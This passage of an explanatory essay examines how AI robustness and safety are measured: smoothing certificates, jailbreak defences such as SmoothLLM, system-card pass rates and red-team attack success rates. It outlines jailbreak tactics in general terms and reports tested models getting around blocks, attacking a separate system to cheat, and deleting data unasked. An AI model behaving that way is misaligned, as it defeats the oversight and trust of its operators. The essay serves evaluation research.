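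The average radius has influenced research a lot. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the network and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten reported the average radius, and seven based their claim on it alone, without being better at every radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still analyses the average radius, alongside certified accuracy. It notes that the effect of using fewer noisy copies on certified accuracy at a given radius depends on the model and the dataset. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing certified accuracy at many radii, or the whole distribution of vote shares, from which a reader can work out the radii for any number of copies.

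### Small test sets and lucky training runs

Even a well-chosen summary is uncertain if it covers few images, and certification takes so long that test sets are kept small. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos with the standard procedure at over 1,500 graphics-card hours, and researchers usually certify 500. The 49% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported on 500 photos therefore has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way from sampling alone. In the ImageNet comparison by Jeong and colleagues, the three best methods scored 26% or 27% at radius 2.0, a difference of about five photos.

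*RRISE* reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the votes. A one-time calibration then turns these predictions into radii that hold with high probability. Unlike an ordinary smoothing radius, a calibrated radius depends on the calibration images, and such guarantees generally require new images to come from the same source.

Certified robustness can also vary widely between networks that score the same on ordinary tests. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, stopping each run once accuracy reached 99.4%. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance choices in training such as the starting parameters. For each of the first 100 test images, a verifier had five minutes to prove that no change of at most ε per pixel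 could alter the label. Le and Cao repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars.

With ε = 0.007, the ten MNIST networks were certified as robust on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. The standard deviation of their ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was 4.9 to 11.8 points for certified robustness, depending on ε, and 0.198 points for accuracy.

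Le and Cao compare these spreads with improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points, reported in 11 papers without confidence intervals, and conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. This is a fair reason to demand several training runs, but the comparison is loose. Le and Cao used ordinary networks, not ones trained for robustness, and picked values of ε at which proofs go from mostly succeeding to mostly failing, where small differences between networks matter most. Networks trained to be certifiable may vary less.

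A developer might reply that customers get one particular network, so it makes sense to train ten and ship the best. Le and Cao object that this treats luck as merit, and they tested whether the luck lasts. They split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on the first half also did well on the second. On MNIST they did, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. On the Mars images the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 across six values of ε. (Elsewhere in the paper, Le and Cao give 96.3% for MNIST, which matches none of their detailed results, and 45.5% for Mars, which is one of the six.)

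Ten networks and 50 images per half are too few to support firm conclusions about the weaker correlations. A correlation of 0.31 from ten points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.40 to 0.79. The correlations may also be lower for Mars than for MNIST because the Mars networks had few lasting differences in robustness. If ten networks were equally robust and their results on different images were independent, chance alone could give a standard deviation of up to about 5 points on 100 images. Five of the six Mars results have standard deviations between 4.9 and 6.3 points, while the MNIST networks differed by far more than chance would produce. The low Mars correlations are therefore weak evidence that robustness fails to carry over to new images, but they are a good reason not to choose the most robust network from a single set of 100.

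### Fog, sketches and an unfamiliar hospital

Both halves of Le and Cao's test came from the same collection. A deployed system also receives kinds of images that the developer never tested, and in 2021 and 2022 researchers measured how certified robustness changes on such images.

*Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) certified smoothed classifiers on standard test photos and on copies with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, snow and fog. With basic noise training, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.461 on the clean photos and 0.363 across the damaged ones. The radius varied by type of damage, averaging 0.448 with added random noise, 0.187 with fog and 0.137 with low contrast. On ImageNet, the average radius fell by 57%, from 0.600 to 0.256.

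The certificates on foggy photos are as valid as the others, but the certified radii are smaller or the classifier gets the label wrong. The summary figure for photos taken in mixed weather is a weighted average, like the earlier failure rates for mixed traffic. If 30% of the CIFAR-10 photos were foggy, the figure would fall from 0.461 to about 0.38.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues trace the weakness to the noise used in training. Random noise changes each pixel separately, so the network learns to handle fine-grained disturbances, whereas fog and low contrast alter large areas smoothly. To check this, they added artificial wave patterns to the photos and found small radii for broad waves and larger ones for fine waves. They also found that networks built to withstand damaged images, without certificates, stayed fairly accurate on the same photos, so the photos were not too hard to recognise.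 Training on a wider range of disturbances raised the CIFAR-10 average on damaged photos from 0.363 to 0.460, but the average for fog was still only 0.275.

Jeong and colleagues repeated the test on 500 photos for each kind of damage and also reported the share that the classifier labelled correctly. The last column below shows the mean radius among the correct answers, which is the average radius divided by that share. The figures are for basic noise training.

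| CIFAR-10 photos | Labelled correctly | Average certified radius | Mean radius of the correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.6% | 0.424 | 0.55 |
| Random noise | 70.8% | 0.412 | 0.58 |
| Snow | 67.0% | 0.346 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 52.4% | 0.197 | 0.38 |
| Low contrast | 39.4% | 0.146 | 0.37 |

Fog reduces the average certified radius by 54%, because the classifier makes more mistakes and because the radii are smaller on the photos it still gets right. Either effect alone would reduce the average by about 32%.

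The method that Jeong and colleagues proposed, which favours easy images, had the best average radius or tied for it on every kind of damage. In fog, its average radius was 0.293, about 1.5 times that of basic training, but it labelled 257 of the 500 foggy photos correctly, compared with 262 for basic training. The five-photo difference could be chance, but a reader who saw only the averages would have expected the method to be clearly better at recognising things in fog.

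Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They used a dataset that shows the same kinds of object in four styles: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. When they trained on three styles and certified on the fourth, the average certified radius fell by only about 6%.

Part of the difference may come from how the average radius is calculated. Alhamoud and colleagues describe their figure as the average radius of *correctly classified* samples. If they computed it that way, mislabelled images are left out instead of counting as zero, and the fall in fog in the table above would be 32% rather than 54%. Their other results suggest that they did. After training with noise, their networks correctly labelled 91% of noisy images in the familiar styles and 75% in the new one, at a noise level of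 0.25. If mistakes had counted as zero, the average radius of the correctly labelled images would have had to be about 14% larger in the new style for the overall average to fall by only 6%, and there is no obvious reason why it would be.

The experiments differ in their training data too. Networks trained on three styles have to rely on features that survive a change of style, whereas the networks in the fog tests had seen only one kind of photo. A change from cartoons to sketches may also harm a smoothed classifier less than the broad, smooth changes that fog makes. Nobody appears to have varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

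Alhamoud and colleagues also trained networks to detect tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and certified them on images from a fifth. Certified accuracy fell four times as much as it had between the artistic styles.

The visual similarity between new and old images did not predict such falls in this study, so a developer could not have used it as a linking assumption. By a standard measure, photos looked least like the other three styles, yet certified robustness carried over to them best. For certificates against shifting the image sideways or up and down, the average radius was even higher on the unfamiliar photos than on the training styles.

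The classifiers in these tests are several years old, and newer tests of this kind are hard to find, so certified robustness may well fall by a different amount today. A developer with a few hundred images from the intended setting can measure the fall directly, because certifying an image doesn't require knowing where it came from.

### Certificates for language models

Chatbot developers would like similar guarantees against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. However, smoothing is hard to apply to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that Gaussian noise suits pixel values because they vary continuously, whereas words are discrete. Some of the model's input is also a fixed template that has to stay intact. The paper proposes a certificate based on randomly removing parts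 of the input.

According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025), the 2023 defence SmoothLLM came with the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM targets attacks that attach a specially built string of characters to a harmful request. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes a random 10% or so of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then returns a response that agrees with the majority, so if most copies lead to a refusal, the user gets a refusal.

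SmoothLLM helps if the attack string is fragile. Its original certificate assumes that the string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, so the certificate holds only for attacks that are this fragile. The certificate for an image doesn't need this assumption.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra checked the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests and two published attack methods. The attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, and it didn't reach zero. They therefore replaced the assumption with the weaker one that an attack with at least k changed characters succeeds with probability at most ε. They estimated k and ε from curves fitted to the observed attacks, so the reference data for this certificate are a sample of attacks.

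The paper's formula implies that the original assumption was too optimistic, although the paper describes it as too conservative. Setting ε to zero gives the original certificate, and the guaranteed protection falls as ε rises. If real attacks sometimes still work after k changes, the original certificate overstated the protection.

Their worked example shows how the new version operates. A company will accept ε = 5%. For one attack method on Llama 2, with SmoothLLM changing characters scattered through the prompt, the fitted success rate is

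0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 at random. At least six of the changes land in the attack string about 97.7% of the time. Each copy is then safe with a probability of at least 0.977 × 0.95, or about 93%. If the copies are independent and a tie counts as safe, a vote among ten copies goes wrong less than once in 40,000 times.

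The data don't support that last step. Kumarappan and Mehrotra define ε for a single attack string, but the fitted curve pools many strings. Suppose 95 of 100 strings always fail after six changes and the other five always work. The pooled rate is still 5%, but on those five strings nearly every copy with enough changes produces a harmful answer, so extra copies don't help. About 5% of attacks would get through, instead of one in 40,000. An attacker who can try many strings will also keep the ones that work.

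The numbers also depend on how SmoothLLM changes the text. Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted another curve for replacing one continuous block of characters:

0.165·e^(−0.112k) + 0.043.

On this curve, reaching 5% takes 28 changed characters rather than 6, and no number of changes brings the rate below 4.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not apply beyond the combinations of model and attack they tested. They also assume that the attacker can't adjust the string in response to the random changes. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a newer defence and a general theory of smoothing defences, and reports good results against attacks designed to get around the new defence. Those tests include harder attacks, but they can't show that the next attack will be equally fragile.

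## What does a pass rate on a safety test suite measure?

The usual evidence that a chatbot is safe is its pass rate on a suite of prompts that might draw out harmful answers. A pass rate, unlike a certificate, guarantees nothing about other prompts, even slightly reworded versions of the ones in the suite.

To build a suite, a developer decides which harms to cover, where to get prompts, which prompts to keep and what counts as a failure. Each decision affects the score, and together they can change it greatly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the document reporting the model's tests at release, provides an example. On a set of difficult conversations related to harassment, GPT-5.5 passed 82.2% of the time and failed 17.8%. OpenAI estimated that in ordinary traffic, 0.056% of the model's turns in conversation would be flagged for harassment.

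### Which harms to cover

The difficult conversations come from OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, a suite that covers nine kinds of restricted content. The table shows the pass rates of GPT-5.5 and its predecessor.

| Kind of content | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 100% | 99.3% |
| Harassment | 79.0% | 82.2% |
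| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Violence (graphic gore) | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.5 did better than its predecessor in three categories and worse in six. The simple average of the nine scores fell from 93.6% to 91.8%. If the suite had covered only violent illicit behaviour, harassment and gore, the average would have risen from 86.4% to 88.2%. Averaging this way also gives a failure about gore the same weight as one about the sexual abuse of children, which few people would accept. OpenAI reports the categories separately and says most of the declines are not statistically significant.

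Some of the sets appear to be small. OpenAI doesn't print the number of conversations beside the scores, but the scores imply a minimum. For extremism, every score in this card and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, is 92.5%, 96.2%, 98.1% or 100%. If each conversation counts once, the smallest set that can produce all four scores has 53 conversations, and the scores correspond to four, two, one and no failures. For gore, the two cards contain seven different scores, which require at least 65 conversations.

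If those sizes are right, GPT-5.5's decline on extremism comes from four failures, compared with none for its predecessor. Two equally safe models would show a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. Even if the 84.6% score on gore is used only to estimate the pass rate on similar difficult conversations, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 74% to 91%.

### Where the prompts come from

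A developer can generate test prompts from a written safety policy. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes a platform that turns such policies into adversarial prompts and uses an AI rater to score the answers. A suite like this can include harms that no user has attempted yet, but only in the forms that the policy and the prompt-writing program suggest.

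Test suites can also draw their prompts from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench, which makes the suites easy for outsiders to check. But these prompts have little in common with the ordinary chat logs that Kaur examined, so a pass rate on them is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will see a harmful answer.

OpenAI models its suite on challenging examples from real use of its products. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the conversations are in several languages, and most have many rounds of prompt and reply. Length matters because a user can lead a model towards a harmful answer gradually, and a suite of single prompts can't test for this.

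A test suite modelled on past use can still miss new uses. Models now act through other software as well as answering questions, and a chat suite doesn't test those actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes separate test sets that check the model's actions as well as its final reply.

### Keeping only the hard prompts

By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models passed almost all of its earlier test suite for restricted content. The results could no longer show small changes in safety, and OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing them. It built the newer suite around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that error rates on this suite are not representative of average traffic.

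The pass rate on a test suite built from past failures depends on which model produced those failures. If two chatbots each fail on 100 of 10,000 prompts, with 20 prompts in common, a suite built from the first chatbot's failures will give the first a pass rate of 0% and the second 80%. A suite built from the second chatbot's failures will reverse the scores, although both chatbots fail equally often on the original 10,000 prompts.

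A suite built from a model's past failures also includes prompts that the model failed by chance. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of failing on every one of 10,000 prompts, a single run will produce about 100 failures. If the developer reruns the same chatbot on those 100 prompts, it will pass about 99 of them. Its pass rate on those prompts will seem to have risen from 0% to about 99%, even though the model hasn't changed. Rerunning the older model on the finished suite removes this error, but the older model is still at a disadvantage if the suite targets its particular weaknesses.

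To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused 97.3% of the "high risk" biology prompts, while GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. OpenAI notes that the low scores are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models.

Astra's improvement is probably real. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, and Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt to the model they are attacking. But the difference between 5.8% and 97.3% doesn't measure how much safer Astra is against attacks in general, because the prompts that are hardest for one model may not be hardest for the next. Of the test's five categories, both older models did best on cybersecurity, at 57% and 59%, while Astra did worst on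 it, at 91.5%.

### What the grader counts as a failure

A language model grades the answers in OpenAI's suite. An answer passes if it contains nothing the relevant policy disallows, whether or not it refuses the request.

The grader can misapply the policy. GPT-5.5's pass rate for hate was 86.8%, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. A model that refused to translate hateful text would have scored higher without being any safer under those policies, and would have been less useful to a content moderator who needed to know what a post meant.

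Graders can also miss failures, but a developer has less reason to investigate a score that looks good. If it checks only the disappointing results, it will correct just the grading errors that make the model look bad.

Comparing graders with people helps, but people make mistakes too. Contreras's platform uses a rater validated against human judgements. OpenAI similarly checked a grader that looks for factual errors, and it agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. Agreement with people therefore doesn't measure a grader's accuracy, and the 75% figure covers factual claims, not judgements about harassment or hate.

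A pass-or-fail grade also leaves out how severe a failure is. One of the GPT-5 models did significantly worse than its predecessor on a category of exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and found that they broke the policy but were not severe. The pass rate would have been the same if the answers had been much worse.

Other scoring decisions can change which model scores highest. HealthBench tests how well and how safely models answer health questions, and longer answers can earn more points because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusted the scores of GPT-5.5 and four earlier models, subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. With the same answers, GPT-5.1 had the highest of the five scores before the adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9).

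A pass rate also depends on whether the test scores individual claims or whole responses. On conversations in which users had reported factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. Its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. Readers need the per-claim figure to judge a single sentence and the per-response figure if they will act on the whole answer.

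A test scored only on harm can give a high score to a model that does very little. In a test of whether models overwrite users' data while carrying out a task, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding damage, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI also required the models to complete the task correctly, both scored 0.44. A model that never changed a file would presumably get a perfect score under the first rule and zero under the second.

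### How the mix of safe and unsafe items enters the score

Some safety tests contain both harmful and harmless items, and the model has to tell them apart. The R-Judge benchmark, for example, tests whether language models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Because of the way the score is calculated, it can change with the share of unsafe items in the test, even if the model's ability stays the same.

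A common score is F1, which combines two quantities. *Precision* is the share of the items labelled unsafe that really are unsafe, and *recall* is the share of the unsafe items that the model labels unsafe. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model that labels everything "unsafe" catches every unsafe item, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of unsafe items in the test, π. Its score is therefore

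F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69. If only 10% of the records were unsafe, it would get 0.18. The table compares this model with a hypothetical judge that catches 80% of unsafe records and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

| Share of unsafe records | F1 of always answering "unsafe" | F1 of the hypothetical judge |
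|---|---|---|
| 52.7% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The judge is equally good at recognising unsafe records in all three rows. Its F1 score falls because safe records become more common, so a growing share of its warnings are false alarms. Someone comparing scores from different tests could prefer the useless model at 52.7% to the useful judge at 10%. Publishing the share of unsafe items, or the score of a model that always gives the same answer, would prevent this mistake.

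An ordinary percentage of correct responses has a similar problem. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether OpenAI's models and their safeguards refuse dangerous biology requests and allow harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

If these results were combined into one pass rate, which model scored higher would depend on the share of dangerous requests. If half the requests were dangerous, Astra would handle 89.1% correctly and Sol 82.6%. If 5% were dangerous, Sol would lead by 97.4% to 94.7%. The models would tie at about 18%. OpenAI reports the rates for dangerous and harmless requests separately, which lets readers weigh missed dangers against needless refusals themselves.

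### The same models on ordinary traffic

To estimate how often a new model will break its policies in ordinary use, OpenAI does the following before release:

1. It takes past conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed.
2. It discards the last reply in each conversation and has the new model write another.
3. It uses an automated system to label the new replies that seem to break a policy.

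This is how OpenAI arrived at 0.056% for harassment, or 56 turns in every 100,000. The 17.8% failure rate on the difficult conversations is about 318 times as high.

The suite's 17.8% is a share of conversations about harassment selected for difficulty, while the 0.056% is a share of all turns, most of which are presumably about something else. Their ratio therefore doesn't show how much harder the suite is than ordinary conversations about harassment. The traffic figure would be 0.056% if about 0.3% of turns were as difficult as the suite and the model never failed on the rest, or if 5.6% of turns touched on harassment and the model failed on 1% of them.

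The two figures also use different labels. A failure in the suite is an answer that the policy disallows, while the traffic figure counts turns marked as *potentially* violating the policy. When violations are rare, even a very accurate labeller can flag more harmless turns than violating ones. If it wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, nearly the whole estimate.

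In July, OpenAI forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would violate the harassment policy, less than a sixth of the April figure for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI had changed its procedure substantially, and says the April estimates aren't comparable with rates under the new one. When it put both models through the new procedure, the difference in harassment was not statistically significant, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from the change in procedure. If GPT-5.5's true rate was also near 8.6 per 100,000, the ratio of 318 would become about 2,000.

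OpenAI tested the new procedure by using it to simulate GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own past traffic, then comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. The typical error was a factor of 1.2, so a forecast of 50 per 100,000 would usually mean a real rate between about 42 and 60. This is good evidence that replacing the last reply doesn't distort the rates much. It doesn't test the labels, because a labeller that mislabelled translations would do so in both sets of replies.

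OpenAI's sample also excludes conversations with images or other media, and users who don't allow the company to use their data to improve its models. People who misuse a chatbot may be more likely to withhold that permission, in which case the forecast would be too low.

Difficult prompts and ordinary traffic can point in different directions when a developer compares two models. The table shows two cases from OpenAI's cards.

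| Category and models compared | Failure rate on difficult conversations | Estimated rate in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 | 21.0% to 17.8% | 0.047% to 0.056% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.6% to 5.2% | 0.05% to 0.07% |

The harassment comparison is weak evidence. OpenAI based the GPT-5.4 estimate, originally published as a pass rate of 99.9534%, on conversations with GPT-5.2, and the GPT-5.5 estimate on conversations with GPT-5.4. OpenAI also said that the method was experimental at that stage and sometimes had significant biases.

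The comparison for sexual content is better, because OpenAI ran both models through the same simulation. The suite showed almost no difference between them, but the simulation predicted a 40% increase in violations. OpenAI considers the increase statistically significant, although it used a lenient test that could flag up to one category in ten when nothing had changed. It concluded that the violation rate was still low and the model met its safety bar.

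Improvements on a test suite sometimes match improvements in real use. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, a reduction of 64%. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The fixed set predicted the relative improvement fairly well, even though its scores couldn't be read as rates in real use. This comparison covers only one behaviour and one pair of models, so it doesn't establish that other suites predict improvements equally well.

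To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated its own employees' coding tasks. On 54,218 tasks, its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra, 53% fewer than the 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious misbehaviour means actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

Tests designed to provoke misbehaviour showed larger improvements. In one, the model encountered a warning or access restriction during its work and tried to get around it in 19% of runs, down from 64%. In another, OpenAI gave the model extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an opportunity to cheat by attacking a separate system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. The measured reduction in misbehaviour was therefore 53%, 70% or 100%, depending on the data. OpenAI cautions that even the simulated coding tasks do not directly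 measure safety for outside customers, whose work differs from that of its employees.

### When the suite changes

Developers have good reasons to replace old tests. The jailbreak test in the GPT-5 card inserted known jailbreaks into prompts from the older refusal suite, and GPT-5's reasoning model passed between 99.5% and 99.9% of them, depending on the category. Before the launch of GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced this test with a harder one in which attackers adjust their approach over several messages. It later dropped two tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models passed nearly every case.

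Replacing a test suite with a harder one makes it difficult to track safety over time. A lower score on the harder suite doesn't mean that the new model is worse, and a reader can't tell how the new model would have done on the old suite. If a later model became worse at handling easy prompts, the published results might not show it.

OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores between cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. It reruns some earlier models so that readers can compare models within a card. For example, seven of the eight GPT-5.5 scores that appear in both the April and July cards changed. The model's pass rate fell from 97.9% to 94.0% for violent illicit behaviour and from 95.9% to 91.7% for self-harm. For gore it fell from 84.6% to 80.0%, although OpenAI says that it renamed that category without changing the evaluation. The reruns used recent versions of the models,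 and chance may account for some of the differences.

The largest change was in the hate category, where GPT-5.5's score rose from 86.8% to 100%. OpenAI had merged this category with harassment, where the model had scored 82.2%. In a note on the table, OpenAI explained that the two categories overlapped, but not how a model with failures in both had none in the merged set. Correcting the grader's mistake about translations might explain part of the increase.

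Even scores within the July table may not be comparable. The scores of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match those in the April table in all eight categories, including hate. This suggests that OpenAI copied the older models' scores and reran only GPT-5.5. If so, the hate row combines scores for three models on the old set with scores for four newer models on the merged set, and the rise from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 to 100% for GPT-5.5 doesn't measure progress.

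Small revisions to a test can also change a model's score. One of the tests for GPT-6 Astra checks what a model does after an automated reviewer blocks one of its commands. In the card of 3 September, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs. On 22 September, OpenAI added results from a slightly updated version of the test, and Sol's figure was 7.3%. Astra made no attempts in either version. If someone compared Sol's original 5% with a newer model's score on the updated test, part of the difference could come from the change in the test.

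## What does red teaming cover, and what does it show when it finds nothing?

A red team looks for prompts that aren't already in a fixed test suite, and changes its approach when an attempt fails. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, notes in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that red teaming often draws on outside researchers. Red teamers may give the model a role to play, write in code, swap incriminating words for innocent ones, spread a request over a long conversation, or have another AI model generate the attacks.

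If a red team gets one harmful answer from a system, that proves the system can produce it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and such a proof doesn't need a representative sample of attacks. A null result, where the red team finds no failure, is much harder to interpret. The system may be hard to break, but the team may also have lacked skill, stopped too early, or defined failure so strictly that real problems didn't count.

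### Three meanings of "coverage"

Developers often describe a red-team exercise by what it covered, which may mean the kinds of harm the team tried to cause, the kinds of attack it used, or the amount of work it did.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released for general use in September 2026, uses "coverage" to mean coverage of harms. Anthropic lists categories of harmful cyber activity and measures the share of examples flagged by the model's *classifiers*, separate AI systems that block dangerous exchanges. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of this scale, but the scale includes only the listed harms. Anthropic explains in its description of the safeguards that online fraud without malware, for instance, is outside the classifiers' scope.

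A team can also cover a category without exploring it well. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked red teamers to get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over 30 reports contained a successful answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. The same system would have looked far more secure if they had asked only the hardest question.

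Coverage of attack families has a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues tested a later version of their classifiers on 5,681 attacks using techniques kept out of the training data, and the guarded model refused over 95% of them. That is better evidence than a test on familiar attacks, but the test still covered only techniques somebody had thought of. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the design further in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found two more families that could get past it. One scatters a request through harmless material, and the other disguises the answer.

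Effort is the easiest kind of coverage to report but the hardest to interpret. Anthropic reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants in their exercise worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs calibrated against participants' self-reported hours, and they warn that it may be too high.

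None of these figures is a share of all possible attacks, because nobody knows how many there are. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 words, so any exercise tries practically none of them. That fraction means little, since most of those prompts are gibberish and many of the rest would get the same response. The useful total would be the number of distinct attacks that work, but a developer would have to find them all to count them.

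### What an attack success rate estimates

Red teams increasingly report an attack success rate as well as a list of flaws. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, treat this rate as an estimate of a probability that has three ingredients:

- a success criterion, which defines the responses that count as harmful;
- a distribution of goals, meaning the mix of harmful requests that attackers want the system to fulfil;
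- the attack conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge, resources and number of tries.

A dispute in June 2026 was about what counts as a successful attack. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak must get past the separate classifiers and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. It said that some of the outputs came from another model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The attack may well have succeeded if success means getting the model to continue after it has refused, but it failed by Anthropic's criterion.

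Judging an attack by whether the model complied can also miss how useful the answer is. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, which it normally answered with 74.2% accuracy. When they used two attacks that disguise the text of the questions, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker who got past the safeguards this way would have been using a much less competent model.

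Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. *Measurement validity* means the reported rates measure those probabilities accurately.

Their main example of incoherence is an earlier comparison of two attacks on the open model Llama 2, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For each harmful request, the earlier researchers collected 392 responses with the first attack and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one, but they collected only one response with the second. The 89% therefore measures roughly how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 31% measures how often a single response is.

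Repeated attempts can explain a gap of that size. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts, and a 98% chance in 392.

The effect also depends on how the successes are spread over the requests. Suppose a model always complies with 20 out of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80. An attacker succeeds on 20% of the requests, whether they try each one once or fifty times. A second model complies with each of the 100 requests 20% of the time. The attacker's average success rate with one try per request is also 20%, but with fifty tries per request they will almost certainly succeed on all 100.

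Chouldechova and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2 on 100 harmful prompts. They tried 49 settings for how the model chooses its words, some of which make its answers more random, and collected 49 responses to each prompt at each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at almost every setting, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses was far higher at the more random settings. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed on any one try, but it also gave prompts that had almost never worked a small chance of success, and many of those then worked at least once in 49 tries.

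Chouldechova and colleagues then asked how much of a sophisticated attack's success comes from the attack itself. A comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported a success rate of 88% for the best one against a version of Llama 2, counting an attack as successful if any of about 50 tries worked. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the harmful prompts 50 times each without a jailbreak, with the model set to produce very random outputs, and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap isn't exact.

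Counting the best of many tries is reasonable when an attacker can easily retry and can recognise a good answer. Such an attacker needs only one success, so a rate based on a single try would be misleadingly low. The single-try rate is a better fit for someone who has to act on the first answer and lacks the expertise to check it.

Even when two rates estimate comparable quantities, the measurements can be wrong. The comparison of 17 methods used prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but one prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten prompts on political activities and found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two plainly acceptable prompts. If a model answers the two acceptable prompts, its attack success rate goes up even though it has done nothing wrong.

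Errors by the judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. If α is the true success rate, the reported rate will on average be

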